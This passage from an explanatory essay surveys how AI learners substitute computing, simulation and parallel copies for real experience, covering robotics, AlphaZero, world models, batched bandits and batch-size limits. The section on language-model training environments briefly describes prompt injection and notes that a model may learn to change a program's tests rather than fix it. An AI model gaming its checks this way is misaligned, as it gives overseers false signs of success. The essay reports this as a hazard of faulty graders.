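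A third problem is that these agents learn from their own estimates. In the corridor, the robot learned the value of each square from its estimate for the next one. While those estimates are poor, extra updates fit the network more closely to its own mistakes. Fu and colleagues tested this by taking the targets that one network produced and training a second network on them. If the first network was small, even a large second network had high errors on new data. Larger networks gave better targets and could learn more from each update.

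World models have a similar problem, because each prediction builds on the one before. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, a 15-step prediction is entirely right 86% of the time, but a 100-step prediction only 37%. A policy that practises for long in such a model may learn to exploit events that can't happen in the real world. Designers therefore start imagined trials from real recorded moments and keep them short. More computing allows more of these trials, but the data still limit how accurate the model can become.

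### Passes over the same text

When a language model runs out of new text, it can read the same text again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of rereading in 2023, with models of up to nine billion parameters. If *U* is the amount of different text and *R* is the number of repetitions after the first pass, the training is worth about as much as one pass over

*U* × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e<sup>−*R*/15.4</sup>))

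of fresh text. By this formula, four passes are worth 3.7 times the text, almost as much as new material. Sixteen passes are worth 10.6 times and forty are worth 15.2 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times, and in practice a model eventually gets worse as it memorises the text.

The formula describes the usual way of training. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues at Stanford University looked for the best method when text is scarce and computing is unlimited. They used 200 million tokens, a tiny amount by commercial standards. With the usual settings, more passes over the text and larger networks eventually made the results worse. The researchers fixed this by raising weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, to about 30 times its normal level. Larger networks then kept improving the results, though by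 less and less.

The Stanford team improved the results further by training several networks separately and averaging their predictions. By the team's extrapolation, the full method with unlimited computing would do as well as the usual one with 5.17 times as much text. This figure can't be compared directly with the 16.4 above, because the usual method in the Stanford study already included repeated passes. The final model need not take much computing to run, since a single network an eighth the size of the group kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

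Feigenbaum and colleagues found the same pattern on Atari, where five separate networks beat one large network. In both cases, separate learners make partly different mistakes, which cancel out when averaged. The learners can also train at the same time, so this way of replacing data requires more chips rather than faster ones.

How much a model gains from repeated text also depends on what it has to predict. Mihir Prabhudesai and colleagues showed in 2025 that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage, benefit from many more passes than models that always predict the next word. Each pass hides different words, so the model has different words to predict each time. Diffusion models need more computing to reach the same level, but they overtake next-word models when text is scarce enough.

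### Experience Distillation

A language model acting as an agent can also learn from a few trials without training. It often does better as soon as its context, the text it reads before answering, includes a record of its earlier attempts. But the improvement disappears when the record is removed. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Experience Distillation, a method that transfers the improvement into the model's weights without further contact with the environment.

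The agent first attempts a task several times, with its previous attempts in the context. A program condenses the record of these attempts. The model then acts as a teacher. It goes back to each recorded moment and decides what it would do there now, using the condensed record to see how things turned out. The agent never carries out these new decisions, but the researchers train a copy of the same model to make them at the same moments without seeing the record. A cabinetmaker's apprentice could do something similar by going through a diary of failed joints and noting what would have been better each time.

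Gou and colleagues tested this on 749 software engineering tasks and six text-adventure games. They compared it with training the model to imitate the raw record and with ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Model | Software tasks solved | Average game score |
|---|---|---|
| Before any practice | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| With the record in its context | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| After imitating the raw record | 8.0% | 17.8 |
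| After Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.7% | 29.9 |

Experience Distillation kept 64.8% of the improvement on the software tasks and 93.4% on the games. Reinforcement learning used 9.6 times as many trials on the software tasks and 57.2 times as many on the games, and still did worse. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference in trials, because it uses reinforcement learning's best score from any point in the run but counts all the run's trials.

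The failure of imitation shows that the extra thinking mattered. The raw record consists largely of mistakes, and a model that copies it learns to repeat them. The teacher's decisions contain no new observations, but they apply what the model had learned by the end of the record to earlier moments. More of this thinking helped. The model kept 31.8% of the improvement when the teacher went through each software trial once, and 64.8% when it went through each trial 16 times. Computing directly substitutes for experience here, but as with the robots, it takes a large multiple of computing to save a modest multiple of experience.

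Gou and colleagues also tried letting the teacher continue from its new decisions in a world model, but errors in the imagined responses outweighed the benefit of the extra practice. On five games, stopping after one decision kept 83.8% of the improvement on average, while adding one imagined response and a second decision reduced this to 57.3%. They tried imagined trials of up to 100 decisions only on Detective, where these kept 19.2% of the improvement, compared with 86.7% for single decisions.

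The method can also run in cycles. After five rounds of four trials each, with the old record deleted every time, the average game score rose from 7.1 to 47.0, though these were the same games the model had practised. Training on 749 software tasks raised its success rate on the other 494, which it had never attempted, from 4.6% to 8.8%. Most of what it had learned was specific to the tasks in its record, and it would need new experience to do as well on others.

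## Replacing the world with a faster simulation

Replay and imagined practice reduce the number of real trials a learner needs, and simulation can make each trial shorter. If the environment is a program, a faster computer speeds up the learner and the environment together, and the time for *n* trials falls from *n*(*e* + *c*) to *n*(*e* + *c*)/*s*. The wait for the environment shrinks too, so it doesn't limit the gain. A simulated oven can bake a soufflé in a millisecond, but how much the cook learns about real soufflés depends on how accurately the program models the ingredients.

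### Forty-four million games of chess

Board games are ideal for simulation. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave the program AlphaZero the rules of chess and a neural network with random weights, and let it play against itself. Before each move, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, using the rules to work out each new position. It then trained the network to predict the move the search rated highest and the final result of the game. After four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program, and after nine hours it had played 44 million games.

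AlphaZero spent about 40 milliseconds on each move, so a game of 90 moves, 45 by each side, took 3.6 seconds. The team used 5,000 processors to play the games. If each played one game at a time, they would finish about 1,400 games a second, or 45 million in nine hours, which fits the reported total. The speed therefore came partly from playing each game quickly and partly from playing thousands at once.

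AlphaZero learned inefficiently by human standards. Assuming it played at an even pace throughout training, it had played about 19 million games when it overtook Stockfish, roughly a hundred times as many as a person could play at ten a day for fifty years. Played one after another on a real board, at ten minutes each, those games would have taken about 360 years. Poor sample efficiency did little harm because each simulated game took very little time.

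A computer can work out the result of a chess move almost instantly, so AlphaZero spent nearly all of the nine hours thinking. Processors ten times as fast would have cut the time to about 54 minutes. The rules of chess are also complete and exact, so a simulated game is real chess, and AlphaZero could play Stockfish without further adjustment.

### Counting interactions or hours

The best learning method therefore depends on whether experience or time is scarce. Hamed, Naik and colleagues compared three methods on 18 simulated control tasks in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026). PPO, the usual choice for training robots in simulation, learns from each batch of experience and then discards it. Soft Actor-Critic replays past experience, and TD-MPC2 does the same but also plans with a world model.

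Soft Actor-Critic and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer interactions with the environment, but PPO often took the least time to reach a high score. This reversal was clear on a task called finger-spin, in which a simulated finger keeps an object turning. PPO was faster because it collected experience from 2,048 copies of the environment at once, while the other two used one copy each.

Suppose a wasteful method needs 40 million steps and a careful one needs a million. The wasteful method runs on 2,048 simulated robots that each take one step per round, so it needs about 20,000 rounds. The careful method runs on a single simulated robot and needs a million rounds. If a round takes equally long in both cases and learning takes no time, the wasteful method finishes about fifty times sooner. On one physical robot that takes 20 steps a second, however, the wasteful method needs 23 days and the careful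 one needs 14 hours.

Hamed and colleagues used each method's standard set-up, so their result partly reflects the difference between using one environment and using 2,048. Replay methods can use many environments too. The many-robot version of Soft Actor-Critic from Kim and colleagues also matched or beat PPO in wall-clock time. It needed about 20 minutes of training before a real humanoid could walk steadily, while PPO needed about three hours. For climbing real stairs, it needed about four hours and PPO nearly twenty. PPO did comparatively well on simpler robots, but badly when every method had only one environment. Sample efficiency matters much less in simulation than on a real robot, but it still matters, particularly when the simulated physics is slow to compute.

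### What the simulator gap consists of

A robot trained in simulation eventually has to work in the real world, whose rules nobody has written down completely. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys the differences between simulation and reality that cause trouble and sorts them into four groups.

- Dynamics: most simulators treat a robot's parts as perfectly rigid and use simple formulas for friction and contact. They seldom include worn joints or a battery whose voltage drops under load.
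- Sensing: simulated cameras often lack lens flare and distortion, and simulated noise is more regular than real noise.
- Actuation: a simulated motor usually responds at once and in proportion to the command, whereas a real one lags and has some play in its gears.
- System design: real robots suffer communication delays and have safety mechanisms that the simulator leaves out. A simulator can also put every object back exactly in place after a trial.

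A small error in any of these can ruin a precise movement. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) taught a cheap 3D-printed arm to move a chess king between squares 31 millimetres wide. The arm's parts bend by up to two centimetres under load, and a grip a few millimetres off centre knocks the king over.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish these mismatches from the loss of performance they cause. If *J*<sub>sim</sub>(π) is the average total reward of policy π in the simulator and *J*<sub>real</sub>(π) is its average in the real world, the loss is measured by

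|*J*<sub>sim</sub>(π) − *J*<sub>real</sub>(π)|.

Even a small mismatch between the simulator and reality can be serious, because reinforcement learning favours any behaviour that scores well, including movements that succeed only because of an error in the simulator. More practice in a flawed simulator can therefore make a robot perform worse in reality. A large mismatch can still be harmless if it doesn't affect what the robot should do.

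### Randomising the physics

Engineers often don't know the exact friction of a floor or the exact delay of a motor. Instead of choosing one value, they can give each simulated robot a different one, a method called domain randomisation. If θ stands for all the uncertain quantities and *p*(θ) for the range from which the simulator draws them, training looks for the policy with the highest average reward over that range:

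maximise E<sub>θ∼*p*</sub>[*J*<sub>θ</sub>(π)].

A robot that has practised on a thousand slightly different simulated floors can't rely on the peculiarities of any of them. If the real floor is similar to one of these, the robot's policy has a good chance of working there. Some policies also use the robot's recent movements to estimate what kind of floor it is on, and adjust its gait within moments. A robot with such a policy has practised learning about floors as well as walking on them, and it needs only a little real experience to learn about a new one.

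Training on a wider range of simulated physics doesn't always help. In the narrowest setting that Hamed and colleagues tried, mass varied by up to 15% from normal and friction by up to 30%. In the widest, mass ranged from 0.5 to 1.8 times normal and friction from 0.3 to 2 times normal. On the finger-spin task, training on the narrow range gave good results even in test environments outside it. On other tasks, wider ranges that included the test environments often did no better, because they made the task harder to learn and left less practice for each kind of physics. These tests moved policies between versions of a simulator, not onto real robots.

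Training can still be very quick with randomised physics. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used a single consumer graphics card to train thousands of simulated copies of a humanoid to walk. They varied friction, mass and the delay before each movement, made the ground rough, and pushed the robots at random. They also ran policies trained with the same methods on a real humanoid, which danced for over two minutes.

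Seo and colleagues point out that developers usually have to repeat the process. They train a policy, try it on the robot, correct what the simulator got wrong and train again. Suppose this takes five rounds, each with eight hours of training and two hours of testing and correction, or 50 hours in all. Cutting each round's training to 15 minutes reduces the total to a little over 11 hours. Instant training would save only another hour and a quarter, because developers must still test the robot in real time and work out what went wrong.

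### How much real experience is still needed

For some tasks, a robot needs no real-world practice. In *ZeroBot* (Kapelyukh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm photographs an unfamiliar object once. A model trained on web images generates the object's complete shape, including the side the camera can't see, in about ten seconds. The system then trains 256 simulated robots to move the object to its goal, which takes 119 seconds on average. The real arm succeeded in 87% of attempts at tasks such as pushing a can up a ramp or nudging a book until it could be gripped. *Squint* (2026) reports a similar result for camera-guided skills. After 15 minutes of training, the success rate was 96.1% in simulation and 91.3% in 80 trials on a real robot.

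More delicate tasks often need some real demonstrations. To train their chess arm, Kripner and Straka used 10,000 simulated demonstrations, which a scripted player generated with humanlike errors and corrections. They then added up to 256 real ones, which one of them recorded by steering the arm. The full real set contains about half an hour of motion, and at that pace, 10,000 real demonstrations would have taken about 19 hours. *From Human Videos to Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation Data* (2026) used 120 simulated and 20 real demonstrations to teach a two-handed robot each of three household tasks, such as pouring water. The table shows how often the real robots succeeded.

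| Task | Real demonstrations | Without simulation | With simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a chess king | 32 | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Moving a chess king | 128 | 2 of 25 | 18 of 25 |
| Moving a chess king | 256 | 5 to 10 of 25 | 14 to 17 of 25 |
| Three household tasks | 20 per task | 30.0% | 63.3% |

With so few trials, only the large differences are reliable. Simulation helped most when real demonstrations were scarce, and 128 real demonstrations with simulation did better than 256 without. But once the arm had practised in simulation, doubling the real demonstrations from 128 to 256 brought no visible improvement, and the arm still failed in about a third of its attempts. *Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulation helped even with one to two hours of real demonstrations per task. On all five tasks, the robot pre-trained in simulation got further on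 average than one trained on the real demonstrations alone.

A robot can also learn by trial and error in simulation while real demonstrations keep it from drifting towards behaviour that works only in simulation. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested this on inserting a peg into a hole. The real robot succeeded 42.5% of the time, compared with 32.5% when it learned only by imitating the same 50 real and 500 simulated demonstrations. Success rates in simulation and on the real robot generally rose together, but not perfectly, so developers still have to test a policy on the real robot to know how good it is.

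Simulation also makes it practical to learn tasks at which a beginner almost never succeeds. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a model started with a success rate of 1.6% on a set of simulated robot tasks and reached 74.4% through reinforcement learning. At 1.6%, a learner succeeds about once in 63 attempts, or about once an hour if each attempt took a minute on a real robot. Partway through training, the model also solved 39% of longer tasks it had never practised, up from 0.4%, and its skills later carried over to a real robot.

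### Worlds generated from video

Programmers have to write a conventional simulator and supply its objects, which takes time for every new kind of place. Neural networks trained on large collections of video can now generate interactive worlds instead. Unlike the world models that an agent builds from its own experience, these networks can show places the agent has never been.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, creates a world from a written description and draws 24 new frames a second in response to the user's actions. At release, its worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes. In November 2025, DeepMind reported that SIMA 2, an agent that plays video games, had practised in such worlds and improved at tasks there. Google's language model Gemini set the tasks and scored the attempts, so no person had to demonstrate the tasks.

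Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap ran a more exact test in September 2025 with Dreamer 4. Their model learned to simulate the video game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing it. The agent then practised only inside the model, never in the real game. In the real game, it found a diamond in 0.7% of its attempts, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. No earlier agent had managed this from recordings alone, though the low success rate shows that long tasks are still hard to learn this way.

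Genie 3 generates its worlds in real time, at 24 frames a second, so a single agent learns no faster in one than it would in a real place with the same events. An operator can save time by running many worlds at once, but a large neural network has to compute every frame of each. The savings in preparation and risk may matter more. In February 2026, Waymo described a driving simulator based on Genie 3 that can generate camera images and laser measurements of events its cars hardly ever meet, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. The simulated elephant may not behave realistically, however, because the model predicts its movements from training, and there is little data on how elephants react to driverless cars.

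### Practice and discovery

A simulator can contain no more information about the world than its makers and its data put into it. To simulate the apprentice's test of the new glue, a programmer has to enter the share of joints that survive, but the apprentice is running the test to find out whether that share is 50% or 55%. If the programmer enters 50%, about 50% of the simulated joints will survive, so the apprentice could simulate a billion joints in a second and learn nothing new about the glue.

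Information theory states this limit as the data-processing inequality. Let θ be an unknown fact about the world, *D* the data and knowledge from which someone builds a simulator, and *X* everything the simulator produces. If *X* depends on θ only through *D*, then

*I*(θ; *X*) ≤ *I*(θ; *D*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No amount of simulated experience can reveal more about θ than *D* already did. This remains true however fast the simulator runs.

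But people seldom know everything that follows from what they know. The rules of chess determine which moves are good, yet AlphaZero found strong moves that no human had taught it. It also discovered the twelve openings that people play most often on its own. Similarly, an engineer can simulate a bridge from known laws and learn that it will collapse. Such simulations can reveal unknown consequences of known rules, but they can't show that the rules are wrong or supply a missing one.

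For many tasks, nobody knows the rules well enough to build an adequate simulator. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that systems such as the cooling plants of data centres were too complex to model properly. Other tasks, such as assembling arbitrary objects with the same robot arm, vary so much that modelling each instance would be impractical. In drug treatment, the effects of a decision may take months to appear, so the data needed to build or check a simulator also arrive slowly.

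A simulator doesn't have to be right about everything. Aljalbout and colleagues think an exact copy of the world is unachievable, and also unnecessary because a robust policy can tolerate the simulator's errors. They cite experiments in which a model accurate mainly where the robot performs well gave better control than one equally accurate everywhere. A small amount of real data can then correct the errors that matter.

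In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained a racing drone called Swift in a simulator, then flew it around the real track while an external camera system recorded its exact position. They measured how its real motion and its own estimates of its position differed from the simulation, added these errors to the simulator and trained the drone further. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, who had practised on the track for a week.

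This correction worked because the physics of flight was already mostly known. Real flights were needed only to measure what the equations left out, for one drone on one track, and the simulator could then supply as many practice laps as the drone needed. Practice didn't help with anything the simulator left out altogether. Swift didn't account for its opponent, and four of its ten defeats followed a collision with the other drone. It also hadn't learned to recover from a crash, which the human pilots could do.

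With the glue, the missing fact is exactly what the learner is trying to find out, so correcting the simulator would require all the real tests it was supposed to replace. How much time a simulator saves depends on what is still unknown. If the structure of the task is known and only a few numbers are missing, minutes of real experience can make years of simulated practice useful. Otherwise, the learner first has to discover the structure in real time.

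### Training environments for language models

For a language model, a simulator is usually ordinary software. A training environment consists of a starting situation, a task, tools the model can use, and a program that grades the result. In a programming environment, for example, the model has to repair a faulty program, and the grader runs a set of tests. Everything happens inside a computer, so an operator can run thousands of copies and reset them after each trial.

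Such environments are easy to make where a machine can check the answer. In 2025, John Yang and colleagues built SWE-smith, a collection of 50,000 programming tasks, from 128 projects. Their method inserted errors into working code and kept the ones that made the projects' own tests fail. Later that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that an automatic agent had created 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks for its model V3.2. The agent wrote the data, tools, tasks and grading programs, and gradually made the tasks harder. Practice in these environments improved the model's results on separate tests of tool use.

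Other environments depend on people with rare skills. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI developers. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the model reads. Writing realistic attacks takes experienced testers who know how to break into such systems, and the company's chief executive, Peter McIntyre, told Transformer that there are only so many good ones to hire. He warned that if developers try to go too fast, "you'll just produce slop", but added that this could change eventually.

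Money can relieve some of the shortage. AI companies' spending on outside data has grown within two years to billions of dollars a year, according to the article, though they spend tens of billions on computing. But a poor environment can do harm, because language models exploit faulty graders just as robots exploit faulty simulated physics. For example, a model being trained to repair a program may learn to change the tests instead, if that lets it pass.

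Models can already write much of an environment's code, and a faster model could write it sooner. But the sceptics in the article argue that a model can't simulate messy work well until it understands the work, and that it needs experience of the work to understand it. Programming largely avoids this circular problem because tests show whether a repair works. The prompt-injection environments require knowledge of what skilled attackers do, which the builders have to get from the experts at human speed.

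## Learning in parallel and learning in order

When no simulator is good enough, an operator can still get real experience faster by collecting it in many places at once. In one day, a thousand copies of a learner gather a thousand days of experience, which would take one learner nearly three years. To learn as much as that one learner, the copies have to combine what each learned. They still fall behind if many lessons depend on earlier ones, because each copy has time for only a day's worth in sequence.

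### Merging what ten copies learned

In 2021, Steven Byrnes considered how long it might take to train an AI with a brain-like learning algorithm if it needed thirty subjective years of training. Gwern objected that developers could run many copies at once, as AlphaZero's developers did, so the speed of each copy matters little.

Byrnes turned the objection into a thought experiment in which engineers make ten copies of a model with the mind of an eight-year-old. For the next hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a television programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. He asked whether the engineers could then combine all ten sets of memories and skills in one model that was no worse than if it had done the ten things in a row. He expected machine learning engineers to say that they do this all the time, and biologists to say that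 brains never evolved to do it and that there is no reason to think it possible.

Gwern replied that the biologists' answer is circular. Animals can't split and merge, so they would never learn this way even if their learning algorithm allowed it. He also argued that each experience gives a learner only a noisy hint about how to change, so the average of many hints is more reliable than one. Someone about to enter a maze full of traps would want to watch as many other people as possible go through it first.

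Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would be useful, but he didn't know whether it could cut thirty serial years to fifteen, five or two. Some lessons have to come in order, such as multiplication before exponentiation. He was cautiously optimistic about copies learning largely unrelated subjects in parallel, if they merge and split again often enough.

Engineers routinely merge copies of present-day neural networks. All the copies start with the same weights. Each computes how its own experience would change them, and the system applies the average of these changes to every copy, so the copies stay identical. If they trained separately for a long time, their weights could drift so far apart that the average would work badly. The engineers could then train one network on the copies' pooled records, which takes more computing. A brain-like algorithm might not allow this kind of merging,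 but even if it did, Byrnes's point about multiplication would still apply.

### Serial depth

The serial depth of a task is the number of learning steps that must come one after another because each depends on the result of the last. If the depth is *D* and the environment needs at least a time *e* for each step, then

wall-clock time ≥ *D* × *e*,

however many copies there are and however fast they think. The apprentice who needed 1,080 joints to compare two glues was working at a depth of one, because no test depended on another. With 1,080 clamps, the three years of testing shrink to one night. The soufflé cook who refines the technique after each attempt has a depth of 100, and extra ovens don't help.

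Depth also depends on the method, and a learner can often reduce it by using more experience. When the apprentice searched for the pressure at which a clamp cracks a board, each test halved the range, so ten tests on ten successive days were enough. If the apprentice instead tests *k* boards a day at evenly spaced pressures, the range shrinks by a factor of *k* + 1 each day.

| Boards per day | Days | Boards in all |
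|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

Halving the time requires only five extra boards, but getting the answer in one day requires about a hundred times as many boards as getting it in ten.

Some thinking also has to be done in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that some problems are inherently serial, including predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making a sequence of decisions and answering mathematical questions. Each step depends on earlier results, and any shortcut introduces errors. Where the hypothesis applies, running a mind faster helps but running more copies of it doesn't. It concerns only the hardest cases, and a parallel method may still solve most real ones or give a good enough approximation.

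### How many rounds are enough

For some tasks, a small depth is enough. Suppose a health service has several treatments for an illness and will treat a million patients. It wants to find the best treatment while giving as few patients as possible a worse one. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines with unknown payouts. The service's regret is how much worse its patients do in total than if they had all received the best treatment. If the service sees each result before treating the next patient, it can adjust its choice a million times. In a batched bandit problem, it treats patients in a few large groups and can adjust only between groups.

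Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, analysed how much this costs. With *K* treatments, *T* patients and *M* rounds, the worst-case regret grows as

√*K* × *T*<sup>1/(2 − 2<sup>1−*M*</sup>)</sup>,

apart from logarithmic factors. The table shows the part that depends on *T*, for a million patients.

| Rounds | Exponent of *T* | Size of the factor |
|---|---|---|
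| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/2 | 1,000 |

Five rounds do nearly as well as a million. In each round but the last, the method gives every remaining treatment to equally many patients, then drops the treatments that did clearly worse. In the last round, it gives every patient the best remaining treatment. With three rounds, the first covers about 2,700 patients, the second continues to about patient 139,000, and the third covers the rest. Later rounds can be much larger because the treatments still in use are nearly as good as the best, so patients lose little by getting the wrong one.

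The number of rounds needed grows only as log log *T*, so squaring the number of patients adds about one round. Gao and colleagues also proved that no method can work with fewer rounds, up to a constant factor, even if it chooses the length of each round as it goes.

Under a stricter standard, the method must do better whenever the treatments differ clearly, which requires about log *T* rounds. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) shows that going from a fixed multiple of log *T* rounds to *T* rounds improves the regret by at most a constant factor. For a million patients, log *T* is about 20 in base 2. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) notes that clinical trials often have far fewer rounds than that, so the limit can matter in medicine.

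*Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) comes closest to testing the thousand copies. In its model, *k* learners try out options in parallel to find one within ε of the best, and they can share results only at certain moments. If they never share, they learn no faster than one learner, but if they share once, at the end, they can learn √*k* times as fast. In general, no method that shares only once does better. For a thousand copies, √*k* is about 32, so ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, copies that share once can learn in a day what a single learner would learn in about a month.

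Each copy studies only a random selection of the options, which makes its task easier, and spends the second half of its time measuring its favourite more precisely. Many copies never see the best option, but enough of them see and choose it that it stands out when they pool their results. To learn the full *k* times as fast, the copies have to share results about log(1/ε) times, or about seven times for a precision of 1%. If the trials were short enough, a thousand copies could share results seven times in a day, and would then learn roughly a thousand times as much as one copy would.

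### When one stage hides the next

All the options in a bandit problem are available from the start, but in many tasks a learner has to get through one stage before it can see the next. Suppose a corridor has 30 locked doors with ten buttons each. One button opens the door, and any other ends the trial. A single learner that remembers the result of every press needs about 136 trials on average. A thousand copies that run their trials at the same time and share the results after each round can cover every combination of buttons for the next three doors, so they need ten rounds. They finish about 14 times sooner than the single learner but use 10,000 trials. A million copies would still need five rounds, and it would take 10<sup>30</sup> copies to be sure of opening every door in one round.

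Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar limit for a broad class of tasks. They counted deployments, meaning rounds in which the learner collects a large batch of trials without learning from them until the round is over. If a trial has *H* steps, each deployment contains *N* trials, and *d* features describe the task, then in the worst case the number of deployments must grow at least in proportion to

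*H* / log<sub>*d*</sub>(*NH*).

Apart from the logarithm, the number of rounds therefore grows with the length of the task unless the batch size *N* is exponentially large. If the learner has to behave in one fixed way throughout each deployment, the number is about *d* times higher. Huang and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment in several stages. If the first stage doesn't work, patients may refuse to continue, so the doctors get too little data to improve the second. In the Atari game Breakout, a player who keeps losing the ball early never sees a screen with most of the bricks gone.

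The limit weakens if trials can start at any stage. Copies that begin at door 10 or door 20 can learn the later doors while others learn the first ones. Someone must reach the later stages first. A programmer can then save the state of a simulated world at those stages, and a cabinetmaker can similarly give some apprentices half-finished cabinets.

### The gradient noise scale

Neural networks learn in small steps, so their training has a serial depth too. At each step, the system uses a batch of examples to compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change the weights that reduces the error fastest. A gradient computed from a few examples is noisy. A larger batch makes it more accurate, so the system can take larger steps and needs fewer of them. Once the gradient is accurate enough, adding more examples hardly improves it.

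In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed a way to predict where this happens. The gradient noise scale is the total variance of the gradient from one example to another, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. It approximates the critical batch size, *B*<sub>crit</sub>. The number of updates needed with batches of size *B* is then roughly

*K*(*B*) = *K*<sub>min</sub> × (1 + *B*<sub>crit</sub>/*B*).

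When *B* is far below *B*<sub>crit</sub>, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of updates. The learner needs twice the minimum number of updates at *B*<sub>crit</sub>, and 1.1 times the minimum at ten times *B*<sub>crit</sub>. Beyond that, the experience from extra copies barely reduces the number of updates.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this limit in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a language model on mathematics problems and counted the updates it needed to reach 77% on a set of competition questions.

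| Answers per update | Updates | Answers in all | Hours on the same hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

Increasing the batch to 8,192 answers cut the number of updates to an eighth without requiring more answers in total. The next doubling saved only three updates and used 1.6 times as many answers. These counts are rough because Li and colleagues tested the model only at intervals. Training time fell by less than a third because they kept the hardware fixed, so larger batches took longer to produce. They also had to increase the size of each update along with the batch. When they doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 answers without doing so, the model needed 100 updates instead of 60.

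Gwern expected complicated tasks to have a high noise scale, because examples from many subjects point in many directions. An AI that had to learn everything could then use nearly any number of copies. He cited an image classifier from 2021 that learned in 3,000 steps when each step used the whole data set, compared with 117,000 steps on small samples. With unlimited hardware, training on the whole data set at each step could in principle finish 39 times sooner.

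The limit also changes during training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that the critical batch size of the language models it studied was near zero at the start, rose quickly and then levelled off. A beginner's mistakes are probably so large that a few examples show how to correct them. When Merrill and colleagues started with small batches and enlarged them later, their model did slightly better than in its original training run, with 43% fewer updates. A thousand copies are therefore least useful at the beginning, and an operator could add them as the learner improves.

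### 259,200 attempts in 90 steps

*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case in which a large amount of practice had little depth. The team trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on just 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps in which an agent does errands by writing and running code. In each step, the model attempted every task 32 times in parallel, a program checked the 2,880 results, and a single update changed the weights. Over 90 steps, which took 42 hours on 64 graphics processors, the model made 259,200 attempts, and its success rate on a separate set of tasks rose from 32% to 83%.

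An average attempt was 10,979 tokens long. If a single copy made all the attempts one after another at 100 tokens a second, and the apps responded instantly, each attempt would take 110 seconds. All of them would take about 330 days, or 188 times as long as the actual run. At 2,200 tokens a second, the speed of Amazon's Ergo in its fast mode, the attempts would still take 15 days.

The parallel run could have been shorter with more processors. Each step took 28 minutes on average, mainly because 2,880 attempts had to share 64 processors. The researchers capped attempts at 32,768 tokens, which take five and a half minutes to generate at 100 tokens a second. If every attempt had run at that speed, the 90 steps would have taken about eight hours, plus the time for the updates. Only a faster model, shorter attempts or fewer steps could shorten the run further.

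A learner that improved after every attempt might need fewer than 259,200 attempts, but the researchers didn't test this. When they made two updates from each batch instead of one, with half the attempts in each, the success rate fell from 79.5% to 62.1% (measured with a tighter limit on the length of attempts). This shows that extra steps don't help in themselves if they bring no new experience. It doesn't show that learning in more steps is worse, because the second update in each pair used attempts that the model had made before the first, and each update averaged over fewer attempts.

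### Prerequisites

A curriculum is the order in which a learner encounters tasks. *Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (2026) traces the use of curricula in machine learning to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who proposed in 2009 that people should train a network on simple examples before complex ones, the order in which pupils learn.

The serial depth of an education is the length of its longest chain of real prerequisites. Suppose an education has a thousand one-day lessons, in ten separate chains of a hundred. One learner needs a thousand days. Ten copies that merge what they have learned every evening need a hundred days, and a thousand copies can't finish any sooner. If every lesson required the one before, extra copies wouldn't save any time. Byrnes is unsure whether thirty years could become fifteen or two. The answer depends on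 the number and length of these chains, which nobody has mapped for a human education.

### The edge of the learner's ability

Prerequisites matter in reinforcement learning because a learner gets nothing from a task at which it always fails. The method that Pu and colleagues used learns by comparing the model's attempts at the same task. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, there is nothing to compare. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *n* attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

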